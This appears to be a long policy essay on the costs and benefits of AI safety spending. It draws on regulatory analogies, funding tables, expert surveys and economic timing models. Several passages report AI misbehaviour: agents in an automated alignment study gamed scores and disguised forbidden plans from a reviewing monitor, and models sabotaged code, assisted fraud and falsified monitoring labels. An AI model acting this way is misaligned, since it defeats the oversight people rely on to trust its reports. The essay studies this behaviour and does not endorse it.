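The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected to the plane analogy, arguing that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, whereas estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor distrust risk estimates in general for much the same reason.

This objection seriously weakens the table of annual risks. HSE wrote its limits for people who can estimate how often a tank leaks, and converting a survey median into an annual figure doesn't make it that kind of estimate. The conversion is more useful for working out what someone must believe to call the risk acceptable. But the objection doesn't show that safety work is unnecessary, since the FAA requires such work for evacuations whose probability it can't determine.

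Aviation also became safe partly because people learned from crashes. Investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders and find the cause, and regulators require changes to every similar aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX is a recent example. Boeing installed software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it detected an approaching stall, and chose not to describe it in the flight manual or other training materials. A fault in one sensor could activate it when no stall was approaching. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The US Congress changed the certification law in 2020. Following one of that law's instructions, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 emphasising that manufacturers should clearly document certain failures and pilots' response times.

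The regulators corrected the problem only after 346 people had died. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, so methods that depend on learning from disasters would come too late. This is a reason to do more safety work in advance than aviation did. But aviation's early designers were often wrong about what would fail, which is a reason to doubt how well such work can succeed.

AI developers can learn from smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. These accidents help to prevent an existential catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have similar causes. If a weak system misuses a tool, developers may discover a flaw before it appears in a stronger system. But they would get no such warning from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Experts who expect a gradual series of accidents therefore have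 more reason to trust aviation's method of learning from accidents than those who expect the first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery.

Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power as a case where safety rules did harm. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so rules that made reactors too expensive to build may have caused more deaths than they prevented. These critics particularly blame American rules that require radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable". They argue that if reactors become cheaper to run, regulators can decide that more protection is affordable, so the savings disappear. How much regulation contributed to the cost overruns is disputed, since poor project management and constant design changes also raised costs.

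The nuclear example is a stronger argument against restrictions on AI, such as a licensing rule that keeps it out of hospitals, than against safety research. It also shows why it matters that ALARP lets an operator refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A fair calculation of that cost should include the benefits people would lose. Lost benefits are a greater problem above the maximum tolerable risk, where the British rules stop an activity almost regardless of its benefits. If AI could save millions of lives, applying that part of the rules mechanically could repeat the mistake that critics see in nuclear regulation.

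### Who must show that a system is safe

Engineering regulators generally put the burden of proof on the builder. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before selling a new design. HSE says the companies it supervises are "under a duty to control and reduce risks", and its inspectors judge whether they have done enough. Harari and colleagues point to drug companies, which must test a medicine before selling it. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology podcast based on a talk by Harris and Raskin, likewise argues that AI's makers, rather than citizens, should bear this burden.

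This rule makes practical sense because the builder knows the product best, can run tests that outsiders can't, and receives the profits. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a company could protect itself by not investigating. The rule also gives the company a reason to fund safety research, because it can't sell the product without evidence of safety.

Builders also have a reason to present their evidence selectively. Boeing's silence about MCAS shows that a safety assurance may be unreliable if the people who depend on it can't see what it leaves out. If AI companies had to show that their systems were safe, regulators would therefore need their own access to the systems and enough expertise to question the results.

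Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because the state should not limit freedom on the basis of speculative estimates. The aviation precedent doesn't fully answer their argument. Legislatures imposed duties on aircraft manufacturers when everybody could see that planes crashed, whereas people still disagree about whether AI poses a serious extinction risk. Like the strong form of the precautionary principle, a rule that forbids development until a company has proved there is no risk would amount to a ban.

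ALARP requires a company to show that it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, not that its plant is perfectly safe. HSE's guidance also refers inspectors to established good practice, so they often don't have to calculate a probability. For AI, this could mean that a company has to show which dangerous abilities it tested for, what safeguards it installed, and why the cost of stronger ones would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. People could check most of that evidence even if they disagree about p(doom).

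Good practice in aviation and the chemical industry took decades of experiments and accidents to develop. Until research produces a recognised method for controlling AI systems more capable than people, a regulator could confirm that a company had followed the best available practice and still have little idea whether that practice was good enough.

### The calculation before the first atomic test

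At least once, builders did try to calculate the risk that their own invention would destroy the world. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

His colleagues at the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it makes it. The physicists found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature the gas might reach, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. They went ahead with the test in July 1945. In 1946, Teller and two colleagues completed a report that set out the argument in full, but they called for further work because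 the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The probability is less clear than the physics. According to the May 2025 Guardian article *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the physicist Arthur Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating odds of "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts of the interview give three in a million as the limit above which he would have stopped. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these figures imply roughly 800 or 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had made the early calculations, later denied that ignition had ever been possible. The people involved therefore disagreed about whether ignition was unlikely or impossible, even though they had equations to work from.

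A calculation can also be wrong because it leaves something out, even if every step is correct. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The 1945 calculation concerned a simpler question and allowed a safety margin, but a very low estimate is unreliable if it omits a relevant process.

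Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to follow the Manhattan Project's example. In a 2025 paper, he and three students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports that Tegmark's own calculation came to 90%. He thinks it is not enough for a company to say "we feel good about it". He also wants several companies to agree on one method, because a shared result would create political pressure for safety measures.

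The bomb's designers could calculate the energy balance because they knew which nuclei were in the air and could put bounds on how fast those nuclei would react. No equation gives the behaviour of an unbuilt AI system. Tegmark's 90% is therefore not comparable to Compton's figure as a measurement, and a company that preferred a low answer could choose assumptions that gave one. The requirement would be most useful if companies had to publish each step, from the tests a system passed to the chance that its safeguards would fail together. Another team could then repeat the calculation with different assumptions and find which one accounts for the difference between 90% and 1%. Researchers could direct safety work at that step.

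## Whether spending reduces the risk, and what it displaces

In the break-even formula, the share of the risk that a programme removes matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If safety work does not reduce the risk, even a 10% risk does not justify paying for it. Thousands of researchers have estimated the probability of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has asked them what share of the risk safety spending would remove, so Jones had to assume a figure.

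### Current spending

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety, and the available figures cover different kinds of spending. Governments mostly fund institutes that test AI models, while charitable donors fund independent research, training and policy work. Companies employ safety teams but rarely reveal what they cost, and company promises are a poor guide to actual investment. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team working on how to control superhuman systems a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it dissolved the team within a year.

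The largest charitable donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its grants provides $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Some much larger sums are only loosely connected to safety. *300 مليار دولار.. لماذا يتجه عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى الأعمال الخيرية؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has given away $855 million since March 2026, but that total covers all purposes, not only safety. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion. The company calls a safe superintelligence its only product and intends to make AI more capable as well as safer.

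| Organisation | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | £66 million a year | Government funding for tests and research |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Donations it directed for others |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million in 2026 | Planned donations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | Planned grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $855 million since March 2026 | Grants for all purposes |
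| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion since 2024 | Investment in a company that also builds AI |

Some money passes through more than one organisation, so adding the rows could count it twice. Outside the AI companies, the money clearly meant for safety probably comes to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated spending across the whole field at about $9 million. Safety spending is still much smaller than investment in AI. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research companies that raised $23 billion in two years, although fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. The established companies spend far more.

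### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The closest thing to a survey of effectiveness is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

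The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks over the next five years, and then assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With these efforts, it was at least 5% for every risk and stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

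| Risk | Without new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | About 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

Taken literally, these answers imply that sensible safeguards would remove around half of some major risks, compared with the 1% assumed earlier for the $100 billion programme. But the question partly determined the answer, because an expert who accepted that the efforts would be cost-effective had already accepted that they would do some good. The researchers also left the measures and their cost undefined, because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers. Each expert therefore imagined a different set of measures, and nobody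 can calculate the benefit per dollar.

The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. Lowering the probability of a $100 billion loss from 21.5% to 12% is worth $9.5 billion. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the same reduction is worth $950 billion. No one can combine the 24 probabilities into one either, because the researchers did not ask about the combined risk and expect the individual risks to be correlated. If they were independent, eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

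Most experts on the panel who see a large danger do not think it is beyond anyone's influence. That counts against the fatalist who rejects premise 3. The experts' comments suggest that some risks would persist for economic and political reasons. One called the centralisation of power "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Technical research might do little about that. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask which safeguards work, so the results support their call for urgent action more strongly than any particular measure.

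### Progress on measurable failures

The evidence is firmer that spending can correct particular faults in AI models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that makes a language model less prone to political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards).

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on each failure in teams of five. Each agent read the earlier research and its teammates' results, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program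 then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% on a test closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they did not allow the agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

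According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents also did better than people. On deception they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, apart from the chips used for training, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

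In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours, this had closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

### From test scores to the chance of catastrophe

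When training closes 65% of a gap on a test, its effect on the risk of extinction depends on at least three other quantities: how much of the risk comes from faults that the tests detect, how many of those faults the training removes in real use, and how many developers adopt it. Suppose that a fifth of the risk comes from detectable faults, that training removes a quarter of these, and that the developers responsible for half of the risk adopt it. The total risk then falls by 2.5%. If only a fiftieth of the risk comes from detectable faults and the other figures stay the same, it falls by 0.25%.

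All of these shares are guesses, no better founded than the estimates of p(doom) that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. But cheap research can be worth funding even if it reduces the risk only slightly. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, removing 0.25% of the risk would be worth about $32 billion to the United States, by the method used earlier. The shares would have to be many times smaller before research costing a few hundred million dollars cost more than its benefit.

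Chen and colleagues measured failures that researchers already understand, but researchers have no test to improve against when a failure is new or very rare. The team did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable. They also warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability. A half-hour experiment is enough to correct a simple fault, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and each experiment on those would take much longer.

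Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic. They claim there is a consensus that today's standard method of correcting language models, training them on people's ratings of their answers, will not work for transformative AI. They also think developers must solve the problem at the first critical attempt, because people could not regain control after a failure. Success on a model 4.7 times larger than the original is weak evidence that developers would succeed under those conditions.

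Another reason for caution is that the agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the cheating affected the main results, and the agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning. But a system that hid its intentions could raise safety scores without reducing the danger.

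Years of safety spending have also not eliminated such behaviour from companies' leading products. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. The case studies don't show how common the behaviour is.

### When safety work could increase the risk

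Spending on AI safety could even increase the risk. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which later made chatbots far more useful and attracted investment in more powerful ones. If a programme removes 1% of the risk directly but adds 2% by speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems before anyone can control them, it increases the risk overall.

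How much a safety programme speeds up AI development depends on what companies would have done without it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models obey their users, so a charity that funds such work may speed up development very little, but may also add little safety. A donor worried about acceleration can fund work with few commercial uses, such as independent tests for dangerous abilities or methods for detecting sabotage. Funding a company like Safe Superintelligence is much more open to the objection that it speeds up AI development, since the company plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead.

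A second danger is that safeguards encourage people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. Later studies mostly found that seat belts still saved lives, so the effect can be real without cancelling the benefit. With AI, a safeguard that halves the chance of disaster in each use doesn't reduce the total risk if it leads a company to double the number of equally dangerous uses. If the company increases them by half, the total risk still falls by a quarter.

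This is a reason to decide in advance what a safeguard will permit. A company that commits to keeping its models away from power grids can't use a good test result to justify connecting them. But refusing to develop the safeguard makes sense only if people would respond to it so recklessly that the added risk cancelled its entire benefit.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may be harmful because they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher before falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but one from much higher could kill her, so a bystander should refuse to give her the chalk.

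Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

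If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to decide which premise to give up.

An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that making failures rarer is not enough, since the next failure will be worse the longer it takes to happen. Safety would have to be nearly perfect, which is difficult because every safeguard relies on fallible people or equipment, and because causing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. AI could help build the safeguards, but if its abilities to attack and defend grew together, one brief period in which attack was ahead could be disastrous.

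The effect of a safety measure depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that only the first failure counts, that it would do 1 unit of damage if it happened in the first year, and that this damage grows by 20% with each year of delay. The table compares the expected damage when the chance of failure each year is 50% with the expected damage when a safety measure halves that chance.

| How long the danger lasts | 50% chance each year | 25% chance each year |
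|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 6 years | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 10 years | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| For ever | 1.25 | 2.50 |

The safety measure reduces the expected damage if the danger lasts six years or less, and increases it if the danger lasts longer. If the danger never ends, halving the yearly chance of failure doubles the damage. The argument therefore applies to measures that postpone failure without bringing a lasting solution closer. It is much weaker against research that uses the extra time to find one.

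The second premise also depends on what people do after an early failure. A climber who breaks an ankle stops climbing, but AI developers might carry on after an accident that killed 10,000 people. The early failure would then add to the later, larger one instead of replacing it. Cappelen and colleagues call replies of this sort, which look beyond the first failure, "holism". They also consider mitigation, which limits the damage from a failure, as a net does for a climber. The resilience approach is a form of mitigation.

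Someone who thinks that AI will probably never cause a disaster can't use the argument, because its first premise is that a disaster is certain. The argument is a problem for pessimists who fund temporary safeguards. Their natural response is to ask whether each safeguard comes with a plan to stop or to solve the problem before the systems become more powerful.

### Present harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud, but experiments offer little support for this. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

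An experiment with headlines measures attention, not how budgets are divided. A legislature with time for only one AI bill, or a donor with a fixed sum, may still have to choose between reducing this risk and addressing nearer concerns. In practice, though, those nearer concerns do receive large amounts of money. Al Bayan reports that OpenAI set aside $250 million in May 2026 to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic had earlier committed $200 million to economic research on AI.

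Some safety work also addresses present harms. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including social bias, privacy breaches and invented facts. The conflict is sharper for research on hypothetical future systems, because that research does nothing for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

### Other uses of the money

A programme that reduces the risk may still be a poor use of money if something else would save more lives. Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026) describes one alternative, in which the foundation will spend the $1 billion over two years, with 40% going to education, 40% to health care and the rest to agriculture and digital projects such as language data. Speech recognition, for example, has a failure rate below 6% in English and one over ten times higher in Yoruba, a major West African language.

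Bed nets are a harder standard to meet for a donor who wants to save lives. To match their cost per life saved, AI safety work would have to remove about three times as much of the risk per dollar as the $100 billion programme if the risk of extinction is 10%, and almost 90 times as much if it is 0.38%.

Pandemic defence is a closer alternative to AI safety spending because it also protects against extremely large disasters. Shulman and Thornley could price prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring individually, whereas nobody can yet buy a method for controlling superhuman AI. Pandemic defence also covers one of the main ways AI might do great harm, since a vaccine works against an engineered virus whether or not AI helped to make the virus. A government that doubts AI safety research will work but accepts that some of the danger is real has a good reason to start with pandemic defence.

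What AI safety spending displaces also depends on who is paying. A foundation may be choosing between AI safety research and malaria prevention. A science ministry is more likely to cut other research, and an AI company would probably otherwise assign the same engineers and chips to its next product. Since the company wouldn't have spent the money on bed nets, the comparison with malaria doesn't justify letting it spend less on safety.

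### Why companies spend too little

A company can agree with the most worried experts about the risk and still spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that $1 billion of safeguards would cut society's expected loss by $10 billion, and that the company, its staff and its shareholders would receive 3% of that benefit. The safeguards are worth only $300 million to them, so they decline to spend the $1 billion.

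Economists call safety of this kind a public good, since everyone gains from it whether or not they contributed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that companies are rewarded for speed and market share, and that they prefer to keep their plans vague because this helps them deal with regulators and rivals. The experts on the MIT panel assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, but judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

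Competition adds to the problem. Two companies may both prefer that each delay a release by three months for more tests. But each would lose customers by waiting alone and gain by going first if the other waited, so both release early. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without those safeguards. A company has an obvious reason to want this exception, but if every company had one, the least careful developer could set the standard for all.

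Disagreement among experts makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players contribute to a common fund and all suffer a loss if the total falls short of a threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Each player expects the others to give too little, so contributing seems like a waste. AI companies that disagree about when systems become dangerous are in a similar position. Their low spending is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

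Not all safety is a public good. Companies have reason to fix faults that users notice, because a company whose model leaks customers' data loses sales. Safety work is likely to be scarcest on dangers that fall mainly on people other than the company and its customers. Governments can fund research on these dangers, but a company in a race can use the free results and still release its product too early. To prevent that, governments would need rules or liability that apply to all competitors. Mengesha proposes a milder measure, a public registry where companies and agencies file their plans for particular emergencies. Each could then see how the others intended to respond, even if they disagreed about how likely an emergency was.

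### The next million dollars and 1% of GDP

A small increase in spending is much easier to justify than a vast programme. By the earlier American calculation, $1 million is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 3.4 billion. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, that means removing one part in 13 million of it. Spending 1% of American GDP for a decade would cost about $3 trillion and would have to lower the probability by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is less than 1% of a 10% risk, but nearly a quarter of a 0.38% risk.

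A programme can pass the test as a whole even if some of its spending would fail on its own. Suppose that the first $1 billion removes 0.5% of the risk, the next $9 billion removes another 0.5%, and the next $90 billion a further 0.5%. If the risk is 0.38%, each of these reductions is worth about $65 billion to the United States. The full $100 billion gains about $194 billion, so the programme passes. But the last $90 billion gains only about $65 billion, so a government would do better to stop at $10 billion.

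The success of a project that a donor has already funded does not show that the next one will be as good. In their memos, attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, currently limits the field. If they are right, a sudden increase in funding could raise salaries and support weaker projects before it produced much more research.

Spending on AI safety could increase. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential charitable spending, though only part of it would reach AI safety. Much of the wealth comes from AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) asks what would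 happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Many donors would then lose money at the same time. One person Chen consulted replied that this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had slowed. But existing systems could still be dangerous after a crash in share prices. A government could protect long projects by paying for them from taxes.

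Automated research may also change how much money the field can use. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, so $1 million would pay for about 1,000 such runs, not counting the chips for training. These runs need very few of the field's scarce experts, but they need reliable tests. People still have to recognise a new kind of failure and work out how to measure it before the agents can reduce it, and there is still a shortage of people who can do that work.

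## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Disagreement among experts is also an argument for delay. If research or events will soon show who is right, a government that spends now may fund the wrong programme, and one that restricts AI now may give up benefits needlessly. The strength of this argument depends on how much people would learn by waiting and which mistakes they could still correct afterwards.

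### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can build a dam worth $100 million in a wild valley. The untouched valley is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, so its average value is $90 million. If the government has to decide today, it should build. If it can wait a year and learn what the valley is worth, it should build if the value is $20 million and preserve the valley if it is $160 million, which gives an average of $130 million. Waiting is therefore worth $30 million, minus the cost of a year without the dam.

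The gain exists because the dam destroys the valley for good, while a government that leaves the valley alone can still build later. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that planners should subtract the value of the lost option from the benefits of an irreversible project, even if they don't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages, like the $90 million above, choose irreversible projects too often.

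A loss of control over AI could be as permanent as the flooding of the valley, so option value seems to favour slower development. But delay has permanent effects too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Patients who die during a delay gain nothing from what the government learns. Money spent on safety also cannot be recovered, and a ban may be hard to lift once officials and companies have adapted to it.

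Option value therefore favours whichever choice gives up the least that people can't recover, which isn't always the cautious one. A government that funds a safety programme spends money but can still allow or restrict AI later, whereas a long halt loses years of medical advances and economic output from AI.

### What better knowledge would be worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. The earlier loss table shows how large this gain could be. In that table, the programme costs 1 unit and removes 40% of a 1,000-unit catastrophe, and the halt costs 300 units and removes 99%.

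If the probability of danger is 10%, the programme is the best choice, with an expected loss of 61. A government that knew the truth in advance would do nothing if AI were benign, for a loss of 0, and halt development if it were dangerous, for a loss of 310. Its expected loss would be 31, which is 30 less than with the programme, so the government should give up to 30 units for the knowledge.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without knowledge | Expected loss | Expected loss with perfect knowledge | Value of knowledge |
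|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1% | Programme | 7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10% | Programme | 61 | 31 | 30 |
| 50% | Programme | 301 | 155 | 146 |
| 70% | Halt | 307 | 217 | 90 |

Knowledge is most valuable at about 51%, where the programme and the halt are equally good and a wrong choice has serious consequences. It has little value to someone who is already almost sure that AI is benign.

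Real studies are imperfect and may be worth nothing. Suppose the probability of danger is 10% and a test is right 90% of the time, whether AI is dangerous or benign. After a warning, the probability of danger is 50%, just too low to justify a halt. After an all-clear, it is about 1.2%, still high enough to justify the programme. The government would fund the programme whatever the result, so it should not pay for the test. A test that is right 95% of the time would be worth about 14 units, and one that is right 99% of the time about 27.

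Knowledge must also arrive before the choice. Let q be the probability that a dangerous system escapes control before the government has its answer, and assume that the answer, if it comes in time, is perfect. With a 10% probability of danger, the expected losses are

- 31 + 69q if the government does nothing while it waits
- 32 + 29q if it funds the programme while it waits

Funding the programme while waiting is better than waiting without it if q is above 2.5%. If the probability of danger is 1%, q would have to be above 25%. So a government that wants more evidence can have good reason to pay for safety work while it waits, unless it is confident that the evidence will come in time.

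A temporary pause is harder to justify. Suppose the government has funded the programme and a pause would cost 10 units. If the probability of danger is 10%, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers q by more than 34 percentage points. At 40%, a reduction of about 9 points is enough, and at 1%, no pause at that cost is worthwhile.

By the same arithmetic, research on the disagreement is itself a safety investment. With a 10% probability of danger, a study that costs 1 unit, as much as the whole programme, repays its cost if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of settling the question in time. At 1% it needs roughly a 1 in 4 chance, and at the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 2. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% should not fund it at that cost. The study has to address whatever divides the experts. Field found that one group expects people to be able to switch off a misbehaving system and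 another does not, so experiments on whether AI systems resist being switched off are an obvious candidate, though today's systems may be a poor guide to later ones.

### Economic models of timing

Two economic models reach very different conclusions about how quickly to use a dangerous technology, mainly because only one of them includes learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly society should adopt a new technology while learning whether it is harmful. In the model, firms in many sectors can switch to a technology that is more productive but may be harmful. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that the technology is harmful. For example, if people initially see a 10% chance that it is harmful, and a harmful technology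 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, five years without one lower their estimate to about 3.5%. In this model, society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as its confidence grows. Without regulation, firms adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens if the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a sector that can't switch back to the old technology would then have more to lose.

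Their model assumes that years without incident are evidence of lower risk. This is plausible for fraud or cyberattacks, which would probably show up early, but doubtful for a danger that appears only in systems more capable than today's. The model also assumes that the economy survives the disaster, though damaged, so it does not cover extinction.

Jones, whose later model of safety spending appears above, treats extinction directly in *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In his basic model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. A planner who knows both figures should keep using AI until

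value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = g ÷ δ

In the model, a planner uses AI until the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. The first ratio is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while their lives become more enjoyable. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, the planner stops when that ratio reaches 10. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years, during which humanity has a one in three chance of dying out. With a coefficient of 2, it takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold is only 5, which the ratio already exceeds, so the planner never turns AI on.

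Much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life are the same good that extinction would take away. If AI halved a death rate of 1% a year, and people discounted their own future at 1% a year, their discounted life expectancy would rise from 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) = 66.7 years. Someone who cared only about discounted life expectancy would accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 50 ÷ 66.7, or 25%, even if AI brought no growth.

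That figure assumes a choice between deploying AI now and never deploying it, but people can also deploy it later and more safely. In the same example, if the risk today is 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 9.7%. If the risk today is 1%, waiting would have to cut it roughly in half. If the risk is below about 0.5%, a year's wait can't be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer people than would die waiting for better medicine. Two people who accept Jones's point about mortality can therefore disagree about a delay just because they disagree about the risk.

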